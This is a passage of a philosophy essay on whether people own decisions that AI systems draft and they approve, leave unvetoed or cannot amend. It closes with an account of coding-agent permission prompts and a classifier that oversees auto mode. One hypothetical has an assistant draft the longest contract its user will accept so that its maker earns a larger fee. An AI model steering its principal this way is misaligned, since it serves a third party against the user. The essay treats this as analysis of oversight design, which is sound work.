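Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, is more willing to let AI systems produce options. He borrows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, in which a scientist comes up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which she shows there is good reason to accept it. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, as long as it passes the tests. Rivelli thinks AI systems may likewise help find and draft solutions to ethical problems, but that their output never counts as a reason for adopting one. People must supply the values and take responsibility for the justification.

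In Rivelli's procedure for public decisions, experts first state a guiding principle, then work with a language model to draft several competing proposals. A separate committee compares them without the model and can choose one, amend it or send them all back. It must record its own reasons, and "the model suggested it" does not count as one. Rivelli argues that having several proposals forces the committee to compare them instead of just asking whether the AI is right. This is plausible, but he reports no test of it.

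The distinction works less well for decisions than for hypotheses. A chemist can often test a hypothesis without knowing the alternative hypotheses. But whether moving is the woman's best option always depends on her other options. If the assistant leaves out a better one, her reasons for moving can look excellent and still fail to show that she should move. Mistakes in discovery can therefore carry over into justification. Whoever chooses the options also has some power over the outcome.

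Rivelli's committee has some protection against this because it can ask for new proposals and because his experts choose the guiding principle before the model drafts anything. An approver who can only accept or reject has neither safeguard unless someone adds it to the process.

But people leave out good options too, and an AI system may suggest some they would have missed. More options can deepen a person's deliberation when they make her compare things she cares about, but they can also just give her more to read. Which happens depends partly on the options and partly on what she does with them.

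### The job offer with an option missing

Suppose the assistant gives the woman three letters instead of one. She can accept, accept but start a month later, or decline. She thinks about them all weekend and accepts. The assistant never suggested that she stay in her current job and use the offer to negotiate better terms. Her employer would have given her a raise and let her work from home on Fridays, and she would have preferred that to any of the three options.

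The choice to accept rather than decline is hers, because her own standards explain it. But she did not choose moving over renegotiating. If a colleague asks why she never requested more money, she can only say that it didn't occur to her, which explains what happened but doesn't give a reason for it. The move is still hers, I think, but she decided less than she seems to have.

People also overlook options when they decide without AI, and we still consider those decisions theirs. If the woman had written the three letters herself, she might have missed the same possibility. But she would have known how little time she had spent on the list, whereas the assistant's three finished letters look like a complete set. Her oversight might also have reflected something about her, such as a dislike of haggling, while the assistant's might reflect only what most people do when they get a job offer.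 She can still reject all three letters and talk to her boss, but only if that option occurs to her.

### The job offer with a new option

Now suppose the assistant adds a fourth letter, which accepts the post for one year. A note explains that her present firm lets people take unpaid leave and would keep her job open. She had considered only going or staying.

Reading the letter, she feels relieved, then notices that the relief has little to do with work. She had been dreading a permanent move away from her father. She might approve the one-year letter for that reason. Or she might decide that a one-year arrangement would leave her half-living in two places, ask her brother to visit their father more often, and approve the original acceptance instead. She would then be committing herself to the move, in Chang's sense, when she might otherwise have drifted into it.

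In both versions, the assistant's suggestion has made the decision more her own, even if she turns the suggestion down, because it clarified a concern that was vague when she was choosing only between going and staying. Her sister might have done the same over the phone. But if she had approved the one-year letter only because it looked like the safest of the four, the extra option would just have given her another way to drift into a decision.

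## Failing to veto: doing, allowing and silence

Both cases so far use an opt-in design, in which nothing goes out until somebody taps "approve". Under an opt-out design, the assistant would show the woman the letter on Thursday evening and send it 24 hours later unless she stopped it. She has the same power to stop the letter under both designs, but if she does nothing, the letter stays unsent under the opt-in design, whereas under the opt-out design she has accepted a job in another city.

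Under the opt-out design, she might read the letter, decide that she wants the job and leave the letter alone. She might read it, put off thinking about it and remember it on Saturday. Or she might never open the message. Whether she has allowed the decision without making it in all three cases depends partly on what counts as allowing.

### Doing and allowing

Philosophers have mostly studied the distinction between doing and allowing to explain why killing someone seems worse than letting someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that a person could have prevented the harm in either case, so having had a veto does not show whether she did the harm or allowed it. Whether she moved probably does not show this either. Philippa Foot gives the example of an actor who spoils a performance by staying at home, and Jonathan Bennett describes a benefactor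 who lets a child starve by phoning her attorney to cancel a payment. Philosophers dispute both examples, but the examples are a reason not to assume that tapping to approve always counts as doing and staying silent always counts as allowing.

For Foot, a person does a harm if she starts the sequence of events that leads to it or keeps that sequence going. She allows the harm if she fails to stop a sequence that is already under way, or if she removes an obstacle that was holding it back. Letting the 24 hours run out is a failure to stop a sequence, so it counts as allowing. But tapping "approve" might also count as allowing, if the draft was ready to go and the missing approval was the obstacle. Approving would then never count as doing harm, which seems wrong.

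In "Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid" (1993), Jeff McMahan argued that removing a barrier to harm is sometimes doing harm and sometimes allowing it, depending on who provided the barrier and whether it needs anything more from that person. A boy who pulls his finger out of a leaking dike allows the town to flood, because the protection depended on his staying there. A worker who seals a cracked pipe full of poison and removes the seal a year later kills the people who drink the water, even though he provided the seal himself, because it would have held without him.

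Suppose a claimant has applied to renew a benefit, payments continue until a decision goes out, and the AI has drafted a refusal. Under the opt-in design, the agency's rule that somebody must approve each draft protects the claimant until someone approves the refusal. An officer who approves it removes a barrier that would have held without her, so on McMahan's test she does something to the claimant. Under the opt-out design, only her intervention would protect the claimant, so if she lets the file lapse, she merely allows the refusal. By changing one setting, the agency has turned something she does into something she allows, although the claimant loses the same money either way.

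Fiona Woollard's *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) points to the same conclusion. Roughly, she argues that a person does harm if a fact about their behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it, and allows harm if their behaviour only explains why nothing interrupted that sequence. Tapping to approve a letter is part of the sequence that sends it, while failing to veto the letter only explains why nothing stopped it.

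Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, draws the line differently. He imagines that you have taken over a train on automatic control, which is on its way to save five people. You see a man trapped on the track. You could brake, but you let the train run on because you want it to reach the five. Quinn thinks the train's action then counts as yours, because you could have stopped it but let it continue for that purpose. The woman who reads her letter and leaves it alone because she wants it sent is in much the same position as the driver, but she would not be if she had merely put off thinking about it.

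So on Quinn's account, letting the clock run out can be a way of acting. But even if Foot and McMahan are right to call it allowing, the woman may still have made a decision. The distinction between doing and allowing concerns how her behaviour contributed to the letter going out, while ownership concerns whether the outcome expresses what she thinks worth doing. She might tap "approve" just to clear her inbox, without having a view of the letter, or she might allow it to go out because she has thought about it all day and wants it sent.

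The distinction between doing and allowing does not reliably reduce blame either. Quinn thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, because the right not to be harmed takes more to override than the right to be helped. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he does not conclude that an unjustified killing is always worse than an unjustified letting die. If an officer had no good reason to let a wrongful refusal take effect, having only allowed it does little to reduce her blame.

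### How people judge those who do nothing

Most people are nevertheless more lenient towards harmful omissions than harmful acts, a pattern psychologists call omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while his opponent orders it. He wants his opponent to be ill in every ending, but 65 percent of the students rated saying nothing as less immoral than recommending the dressing. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet, 68 percent rated keeping quiet as less immoral.

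Many of the students said that John's silence had not really caused the illness. In later experiments, Spranca and colleagues found that people also cared whether the same harm would have occurred if the person had been absent or had not known she could prevent it. An opt-out system meets both conditions by design, because the letter goes out even if the approver is on holiday or has never heard of it. She therefore has two of the excuses that people find most persuasive, even if she was at her desk and knew what would happen.

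Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the first experiment with 313 people, each of whom read only one version of each story. Participants again judged harmful action more immoral than harmful inaction, by a little under half a standard deviation. But they also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more. Some of the leniency toward inaction may therefore come from doubt about what a silent person wanted, which is often reasonable. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, review evidence that the bias is less general than it first appeared and that people sometimes prefer action.

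Spranca and colleagues call the pattern a bias because they assume that the difference between acting and not acting does not matter morally when intention, knowledge and outcome are the same. Foot and Quinn would reject that assumption, so the experiments cannot settle this disagreement with Spranca and colleagues. The experiments are better evidence of how others are likely to treat an approver who stays silent.

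People also seem to exploit this leniency. In *The Omission Strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011), players had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If the time ran out, a program gave the taker 85 cents and left the other player with nothing. Letting the time run out was worse for both players than taking the 90 cents, yet 28 percent of takers did so, and 51 percent did when a third person could fine them. The fines were lower for letting the time run out, averaging about 14 cents, compared with 21 cents for taking the 90.

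Some of these players may just have been slow, but that doesn't easily explain why so many more ran out of time when somebody might punish them. Many of them seem to have let the time run out on purpose, which is as much a decision as pressing a button. The players who lost their money judged it about equally wrong to take it either way. A claimant whose benefit stops probably won't care much either whether the officer tapped a button or let the time run out.

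A related experiment suggests why silence is attractive. In *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011), some characters pressed a button that plainly had no effect instead of rescuing a person in danger. People judged them as harshly as characters who had directly caused the death. The paper's explanation is that omissions usually leave no evidence that anybody chose them, and pressing the useless button supplied that evidence. An officer who pressed "dismiss" before letting a refusal lapse would find it harder to say that she had just not got round to it. Pressing the button would make her choice easier to prove, but she could have made the same choice without doing so.

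### When an omission belongs to someone

None of us stops most of what happens in the world, so inaction alone isn't enough to attribute an omission to someone. Randolph Clarke, in *Omissions* (2014), suggests that we usually speak of someone omitting to do something only when some norm or standard calls for it. Neither the officer nor her neighbour stopped the refusal, but only the officer's inaction was an omission, because it was her job to check the refusal.

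To be responsible for failing to stop the refusal, the officer must also have been able to stop it. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza discuss a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to swim out. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. They conclude that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for not trying. If the officer's "reject" button was broken, she is likewise not responsible for failing to stop the refusal, even if she never tried the button. A working button may not be enough either, if she had too many files to read this one in time. Owning the decision may not require the ability to stop it, if Frankfurt is right about the willing addict.

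Awareness is less simple, because the woman might know about the letter without knowing that the assistant will send it if she says nothing, or know both without knowing what the letter commits her to. Ignorance often excuses people, but not always. Clarke discusses a person who agrees to pick up milk on the way home and forgets. She did not choose to leave the milk in the shop, but she may still be to blame if, given her abilities, we could reasonably expect her to remember. Similarly, an officer who never opens a file may be to blame for the refusal in it if opening files is her job and nothing prevented her. The woman who was on a long flight when her letter arrived, and had no idea that the assistant would send it, is not to blame.

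### What silence tells other people

Under contract law, silence generally does not count as acceptance. In *Felthouse v Bindley*, an English case of 1862, a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard nothing more. The nephew did not reply, but he wanted to sell, and told an auctioneer to keep the horse out of a sale. The auctioneer sold it by mistake. The uncle sued the auctioneer and lost, because the nephew had never told his uncle that he accepted. The rule stops one person from making another say "no" to avoid a contract. It does not imply that silent people never decide, since the nephew had apparently made up his mind.

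American law recognises exceptions, which section 69 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* sets out. Silence can count as acceptance if a person takes the benefit of services that she could have refused, knowing that the other side expects payment. It can also count if the other side has said that silence will do and she intends her silence to accept, or if past dealings make it reasonable to expect her to speak up. The exception for intended silence fits the woman who reads the letter and leaves it alone because she wants the job. The exception for past dealings is different, because it can bind someone who never intended to accept. It protects the other party's reasonable expectations, and so supports liability better than ownership. (These rules would not necessarily release the woman from the job, since the employer receives an explicit acceptance. Only her assistant hears nothing.)

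Diplomats often treat silence as acceptance, which contract law resists. All NATO decisions require consensus (NATO, 2023), and the alliance often reaches it by a silence procedure. An official circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the allies adopt it unless a government objects in time. *NATO decision-making* (2024), a paper from Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), explains that this lets the allies follow the consensus rule even when they disagree. *To Protect the Pledge* adds that a government with reservations can acquiesce and save face because it doesn't have to cast a vote.

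Greece kept this kind of silence over the Kosovo war. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* reports that every member government knew Greece was uncomfortable with going to war against Serbia. Greece chose not to object because it knew that its allies wanted to act. Its government had the power to object, knew what would follow if it didn't, and had a recognised role in the decision, so others could fairly ask it to explain its silence. Greece also owned the decision not to block its allies, but its silence doesn't show that it thought the war was a good idea.

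NATO's procedure works as well as it does because governments consult each other beforehand, employ people to watch for deadlines, and all know that silence means "we will not stop this". The officer may not have agreed to any such convention. If the agency reports at the end of the year that its staff "agreed" with 97 percent of drafts, when for most of them the deadline passed without an objection, it has treated a failure to object as a favourable opinion.

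### How much a default explains

A default is an option that takes effect unless the person chooses another, as *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) explains. People tend to keep defaults, partly because doing so takes no effort. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* that, in a study comparing people with AI agents, people chose a preselected option about 88 percent of the time.

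People often chose the same option even when nobody had preselected it. The earlier preprint of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), puts that baseline at about 51 percent, so the default raised the figure by 37 percentage points. The high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that people will accept almost anything already selected for them. The human data come from a 2023 study by Frederick Callaway and colleagues, in which players looked for the most valuable of several baskets of prizes and spent points to uncover their contents. The default was the basket with the most prizes, which is a sensible guess. With the default, players' average earnings rose from about 161 points to 175, close to the 184 they would have earned with perfect play.

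Accepting the default was therefore often a reasonable way to avoid paying for information. Players also accepted it actively rather than by silence, since the game offered them a choice between accepting the preselected basket and declining it. The experiment is closer to the woman's two buttons than to her 24-hour clock, and it doesn't measure how many people would let a letter take effect by not responding. Still, it shows why a high rate of acceptance is weak evidence of agreement. If the rounds with and without a default were otherwise alike, around four in ten of the people who took the default basket would have chosen another one without a default. Players also accepted the default about as often when it was not the best basket as when it was.

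### The person who set up the silence rule

The critic of opt-out systems can reply that somebody chose the opt-out setting, and that choosing it was an action. If the woman herself enabled it on Monday, she cannot say on Saturday that the acceptance letter merely happened to her.

The literature on harm contains a similar puzzle. A woman who poisons a man's drink and then withholds the antidote has not merely let him die, because she is letting her own earlier act kill him. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) reports an argument by Nathan Hanna that such cases are hard to classify as doing or allowing harm. Promising reasons to deny that she merely allows the harm seem to imply that withholding the antidote is as bad as doing harm, while promising reasons to deny that it is as bad seem to imply that she merely allows the harm.

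The woman who chose the setting did much less than the poisoner, since she had no particular letter in mind. She is answerable for leaving a powerful tool unattended, and she plainly owns the choice of a rule. But that choice doesn't imply that she has a view on moving to another city, because on Monday she may have been thinking about lunch invitations.

At the claims desk, the agency's managers chose the rule that the officer had to work under. The managers cannot defend a refusal that took effect because nobody vetoed it by saying that nobody decided anything. If they knew that officers would have no time to open most files, they decided that most of the system's drafts would stand when they chose the rule. They might own that policy in the full sense, because they thought about it and judged it worth the errors, even though none of them has ever heard of the claimant.

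### Blame without ownership

Suppose the claims desk now runs on the opt-out design. At ten to five the officer sees that six unread files will take effect overnight. She has time to read them and knows that she is supposed to, but she goes home. One of the files wrongly refuses a claim. She is to blame for the refusal, because she could have stopped it, knew that it might need stopping and had a duty to look. But her own decision was to go home early, not to refuse the claim. She had no opinion about the claimant and would have left the file unread just as readily if it had granted the claim.

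Two colleagues also let refusals go out without responding on the screen, just as the officer who went home did. The first opens a similar file, checks the claimant's income, agrees with the refusal and doesn't respond because tapping a button would add nothing. He owns that refusal as fully as if he had approved it. The second sees that a refusal is mistaken and says nothing because he dislikes the claimant. He is to blame, like the officer who went home, but he also owns the refusal, since what he wanted for that particular person is why it went out.

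Someone who misses a veto is therefore to blame without owning the decision if she could and should have intervened but her silence did not depend on what she thought of the proposal. If the woman knew that her assistant sent whatever she ignored, and she ignored its proposal for a week, her sister can fairly call her careless. But it would be odd for her sister to ask why she chose the city.

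## Accepting or rejecting compared with amending

The colleague who checked the claimant's income wanted the refusal to go out, so his silence expressed his judgment. But an approver can study a proposal, deliberately accept it and still get something far from what she wanted, because she could only accept or reject it. Voters and legislatures are often in this position, and political scientists have worked out how much power it gives whoever writes the proposal.

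### The setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied referendums on local spending, such as votes on a school budget. An official, the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback the law fixed in advance, perhaps last year's budget or nothing. Romer and Rosenthal assume the setter wants the largest budget he can get and knows what the voters want.

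The same reasoning works for a single approver. Suppose the woman's letter commits her to staying with her new employer for a certain number of years. She would like 4, and she prefers whichever outcome is nearer to 4. If she rejects the letter, she doesn't get the job, which counts as 0. The assistant's maker earns a fee that rises with the length of the contract, up to 10 years, so the assistant drafts the longest commitment within that limit that she will approve. She can see exactly what the letter says, so this example leaves out the further problems that covert steering raises.

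The fallback is 4 years away from what she wants, so she will approve any number between 0 and 8, all of which are closer. At exactly 8, she wouldn't care either way. The assistant drafts a letter committing her to slightly under 8 years, and she approves it. If she could amend the letter, she would change the number to 4.

The letter she approves is barely better for her than the fallback of no new job, though her veto ensures that she does no worse.

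Now suppose her present firm announces that it is closing, so rejecting the letter would leave her unemployed. If she dislikes unemployment as much as a contract six years longer than she wants, it counts as −2 on her scale, although no contract has a negative length. She will then approve any contract less than six years from her ideal length. The proposer can therefore get almost 10 years, even though her preferences are the same and her options are still to accept or reject.

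In general, if her ideal is *a*, the fallback *f* is below it and the proposer's ideal *p* is above it, the proposer can get almost 2*a* − *f*, or *p* if *p* is smaller.

| Fallback | She approves anything between | Result if she can only approve or reject | Result if she can amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 5 | almost 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 and 8 | almost 8 | 4 |
| −2 | −2 and 10 | almost 10 | 4 |

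The worse the fallback, the less her veto reflects what she wants. With a fallback of 0, her wishes still affect the result, though in a distorted way. If she had wanted 3 years, the assistant could have got her to approve almost 6, and if she had wanted 5, almost 10. With a fallback of −10, she would approve a 10-year commitment whether she wanted 1 year or 9. Her standards would explain why she approved the letter, but not why it said 10. She would own the decision to take the job rather than be unemployed, but hardly the length of the contract.

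Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that asks voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve, even though its condition has no bearing on how big the new one should be. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a sum that every one of them would rather cut.

They also reach a result they call seemingly perverse. A large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without their approval than if he needs their approval for all of it. When he needs approval for everything, a "no" vote leaves them with no services, and he can use that threat to pass a high budget. So requiring a person's approval for more things does not always give her more control.

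A change in Oregon's rules offers some evidence for this. Until 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often had to fall back on little or no spending. For the next few years, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's amount in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to use the fallback as a threat. The woman's assistant could include a safety net too, by making "reject" send the employer a polite request for another week. Rejecting the letter would then no longer mean losing the job.

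The model is very simple, and Rosenthal (2012) admits in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". A setter who misjudges the voters may ask for too much and get nothing. An assistant that has read someone's mail for years might judge fairly well what she would accept, but that would not harm her if its maker also wanted 4. The proposer's power is a problem only to the extent that the proposer and the approver want different things.

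### Closed and open rules

Under a closed rule, legislators vote yes or no on a proposal as it stands, while under an open rule they can amend it first. Britz and Gersbach (2026) explain in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* that the US House of Representatives uses both.

The setter model makes it puzzling that the House ever agrees to a closed rule, since a majority of its members can choose the rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that a closed rule can leave the House better informed. In their model, a committee can put resources into finding out what a policy would do, and nobody else sees what it learns. If the committee and the full chamber want different things, an open rule gives the committee a reason to be vague, because the chamber could use precise information to rewrite the bill to suit itself. The committee may then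 decide that investigating isn't worth the effort, and the chamber has to vote without knowing what the bill will do.

Under a closed rule, the committee has more influence over the final policy and so more reason to investigate. The chamber can also infer more from what the committee proposes. The chamber gives up some control but often gains more from being better informed, as long as the two don't want very different things and investigating doesn't take too much effort.

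This is a good reason for a less informed group to give up amending, but it applies poorly to AI systems. An assistant can search the woman's mail just as thoroughly whether or not she can edit the letter afterwards. The House can also choose a different rule for the next bill, whereas the claims officer works under a closed rule that her agency chose.

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modelled a legislature whose members each want benefits for their own district. In the closed-rule version, chance picks a member to propose how to divide the benefits, everyone votes, and if the proposal fails chance picks again. The course notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* work out the proposer's share. With *n* members, each can expect 1/*n* of the benefits on average if the vote fails. Waiting reduces the value of that share by a factor δ, so a member will vote for any proposal that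 offers her at least δ/*n*. The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides his own, and keeps

1 − δ(*n* − 1)/2*n*.

If three members are dividing $90 and don't mind waiting (so δ is 1), the proposer offers one colleague $30, keeps $60 and gives the third member nothing. The proposer keeps at least half of the money however large the legislature is.

Allowing amendments reduces the proposer's advantage but doesn't remove it. When Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested the model in an experiment, people divided the benefits more equally under the open rule but took longer to agree. Under both rules, the proposer still got more than the others in the winning coalition. Britz and Gersbach calculate that delays under an open rule can do so much harm that every member would prefer a closed rule before knowing who will propose.

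Britz and Gersbach also question the original model's assumption that anyone who would amend a proposal would vote against it. They point out that a member may want to change a proposal and still vote for it to avoid further delay. The officer does the same when she thinks an award is too low but approves it because the claimant needs the money this week. Her approval is sincere and she has good reasons for it, but it doesn't mean she thinks the amount is right.

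### Formal and real authority

In the setter model, the approver knows exactly what she is approving. When an approver doesn't, the proposer has another source of power. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager may have formal authority over a purchase while the only person in the office who understands the product has real authority over it.

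A person can reasonably approve a proposal she cannot judge. Suppose the woman's new employer offers three pension plans, and she must join one today or none. One plan would be worth 10, each of the others would cost her 20 in fees and penalties, and joining none is worth 0. She cannot tell the plans apart, and picking one at random would lose her 10 on average, so without advice she would join none. But her assistant has processed the small print and recommends the right plan 80 percent of the time. Approving its recommendation is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so she should approve it, whichever plan it recommends.

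She should approve if the assistant is right more than two-thirds of the time. If joining none meant a loss of 5, because she would miss a year of her employer's contributions, the assistant would need to be right only half the time. A bad fallback therefore weakens her veto here too, by making it reasonable to accept a less reliable proposer.

She approved the plan because the assistant is usually right, which would have been an equally good reason to approve either of the other plans. She owns the decision to rely on the assistant, but she has no view about the plan she has joined.

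Aghion and Tirole include overload and urgency in what determines how much real authority subordinates have. The claims officer faces both. She has formal authority over every file, but the system probably has most of the real authority over many of them. Aghion and Tirole also say that giving subordinates real authority encourages initiative, though their superiors lose some control.

The power to amend doesn't help much when the problem is a lack of information. Even if the officer could change the amount of every award, she would still have to know which amounts were wrong. The woman could tell her assistant to choose another pension plan, but she wouldn't know which one to ask for.

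### How a person's answer enters the computation

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements between people and AI systems using oracle machines, a tool from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue using the answer. In their account, the source is a person. They count a question as real only if different answers leave different outputs possible, and they don't count stopping the program as an output.

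They call the arrangement trivial monitoring if the program asks no real questions and the person can only stop it or let it finish. They call it endpoint action if the program asks exactly one real question, at the end, and outputs the answer, and involved interaction if it asks more than one, perhaps with no fixed limit. A route planner could work in any of these ways. It could show the driver one route to accept or reject, let her choose from several, or involve her throughout, from deciding where and when to travel to settling the number of stops.

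On these definitions, the woman is only monitoring her assistant, because if she rejects the letter, she gets no letter. The officer has more influence over the outcome, because reversing a refusal produces a grant. But the woman may have thought about her letter all weekend while the officer barely read the file. The classification covers only what a person's answer can change. Chiodo and colleagues deal with the quality of the person's reasons separately, in a list of ways these arrangements can fail, including fatigue, too little time and incomprehensible output.

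"Trivial" may also be too dismissive a word for a veto. In the setter model, the assistant drafts a commitment of just under 8 years rather than 10 because it predicts she would reject 10. Her veto affects the letter before she sees it, even though the assistant never asks her a real question.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, partly because people can answer a series of small questions more easily than they can choose from a huge list. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million routes. But they also note that the more questions the program asks, the easier it is to see what went into the result, and the harder it is to say which answer, or which part of the program, was responsible for a bad one. This difficulty matters more for blame than for ownership, because a holiday can reflect a couple's tastes well even if neither remembers who suggested the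 destination.

### Feeling that the work is one's own

People who have the final say over an AI's suggestions don't always feel that the result is theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* describes an experiment in which 176 people wrote an email unaided, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. The AI suggested one sentence at a time, only when asked, and writers could ignore the suggestion or accept it and edit it later. Even so, on a seven-point scale, their sense of ownership was about 1 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since the unaided text was always an email.

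For half the participants, the AI adapted its suggestions to a sample of their earlier writing. This restored about 0.43 of a point of felt ownership, even though it also increased the share of AI-suggested text in what they wrote by about 5 percentage points. The suggestions presumably sounded more like them, but a sentence can match someone's style without expressing their opinion.

People may also present themselves as the author of an AI-generated text that they don't feel is theirs, which Draxler and colleagues call the "AI ghostwriter effect". Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, add that people in Draxler's work felt less in control as the AI gave them more support. Reza and colleagues also interviewed 15 writers and found that they wanted to control different parts of the process. Those who cared most about content, such as academics,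 wanted to own the planning, while those who cared most about form, such as creative writers, wanted control over the wording and revision. Just accepting or rejecting a finished draft would satisfy neither group.

People may feel less in control when working with an AI even if they can change anything it proposes. Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, had 12 experienced image editors work with and without an AI that proposed which settings to change and by how much. The editors could alter or remove any proposal, and on average they accepted 35 percent unmodified. With the AI, they made more than twice as many adjustments of their own per minute as without it, but they reported feeling less in control.

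Eleven of the 12 still preferred working with the AI, and the other had no preference. Seven thought the final image was equally their own with or without the AI, four thought it was more their own without it, and one thought it was more their own with it. In interviews, the editors showed only a limited understanding of why the AI had proposed particular settings, which may explain why making more adjustments didn't give them a stronger sense of control. With so few participants, this is tentative.

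Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This finding is useful when the algorithm is better than they are. But being willing to use an algorithm doesn't make the result their own, and being able to modify it slightly may make no difference.

Suppose the woman can shorten the commitment in her letter by up to half a year. If the assistant can predict this, it will draft a letter for just under 8.5 years. She changes that to just under 8 and may well feel that she negotiated well, but she ends up with the same contract as before. The number of edits would therefore be a poor measure of her contribution, and her satisfaction wouldn't reliably show whether she chose the contract's length herself.

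### Choosing, editing and asking for more

Choosing among several drafts helps the woman only if one of them is closer to what she wants than the single letter she would otherwise have got. If the assistant drafts letters for 7.9, 9 and 10 years, she will choose 7.9, the same as she would have got from a single letter. If it drafts letters for 2, 5 and 8 years, she gets 5. Chiodo and colleagues would class both cases as endpoint action, and in both she makes a real choice among three letters. But in the first case the proposer has selected the drafts so that letting her choose doesn't change what he gets.

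Being able to ask for new options improves her fallback, since rejecting a letter now gets her another letter instead of nothing. How much this helps depends on how long she can wait and what she can tell the assistant. If the offer expires at midnight and the assistant responds to each rejection by taking a month off the commitment, she will probably give up well before it reaches four months. She would do better if she could tell the assistant that the commitment was too long.

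Repeated proposals can also favour the proposer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agenda setter who can keep making proposals, adapting each one to the earlier votes, gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback was. This holds under fairly general conditions, even when the voters see what she is doing. But the result is about legislatures, where the setter can put together a different majority for each step. The woman can't be outvoted, and if she thinks ahead she can refuse any step that would leave her worse off in the end.

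A counterproposal makes her a proposer too. If she can make the employer one final offer of 4 years, an employer who would rather have her for 4 years than not at all will accept it. But she needs the employer's agreement, and the employer may know of somebody else who will stay longer. Her assistant has no such right to refuse. If she tells it to change the letter to 4 years and it does, the effect is the same as editing the letter herself.

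Editing gives her what she wants directly, if she knows what she wants and notices that the letter differs from it. But a person who edits still starts from someone else's version. One of the image editors said he was more likely to accept the AI's suggestions if they fitted the project, even when he wouldn't have thought of them himself. The woman might spend an hour editing the tone of her letter without asking whether she should accept the job.

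A careful approver can own a decision without editing anything. But the power to edit matters even if she doesn't use it, because it affects what others can infer from her approval. If she reads a letter she could easily have changed and approves it unchanged, she probably wants what it says. If she could only approve or reject it, she may just have thought it was better than no letter.

At the claims desk, even that inference would often fail. Suppose the agency lets the officer change the amounts and rewrite the reasons but gives her no more time for each file. When she leaves a draft unchanged, she may agree with it, or she may not have had time to decide whether she does.

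## Approving a whole class of actions in advance

The officer would have more time for difficult files if she stopped looking at the easy ones. Suppose 70 of her 120 drafts are routine, and she approves all drafts of that kind once, in advance. She would then have about seven minutes for each of the other 50 instead of three. This standing authorization would probably strengthen her claim to own those 50 decisions. Her claim to own the 70 routine ones depends on whether someone who decides on a rule has also decided the cases that fall under it.

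### From single prompts to standing rules

Coding agents are a good place to see the options because their makers publish how they ask for approval. Claude Code used to ask before most actions by default, a setting now called Manual mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, a prompt shows the command the agent wants to run, and the user can answer yes, no, or yes without being asked again for commands of that kind. If she chooses the last option, the program saves a rule and applies it in later sessions on the same project. It offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

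Users can also write rules by hand. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command by June 2026. Many had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing anything, since a Python program can, for example, delete a folder.

In Plan Mode, the agent studies the project, writes a plan, and normally changes nothing until the user approves it. The user can edit the plan or request changes. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that this moves the user's oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where users tend to want it most.

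Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of prompts about single actions but reject 39 percent of plans. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93 percent. People probably think harder about plans, but these figures don't prove it, because most single commands are harmless and rejecting a plan may just be a way of asking for a better one.

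Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, removes most of the prompts. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what she asked for. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and according to its current documentation, it is also the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. A new user can therefore give a standing authorization by leaving a setting alone. She authorizes roughly "whatever this task needs, except what the classifier blocks", and Anthropic wrote most of the exceptions.

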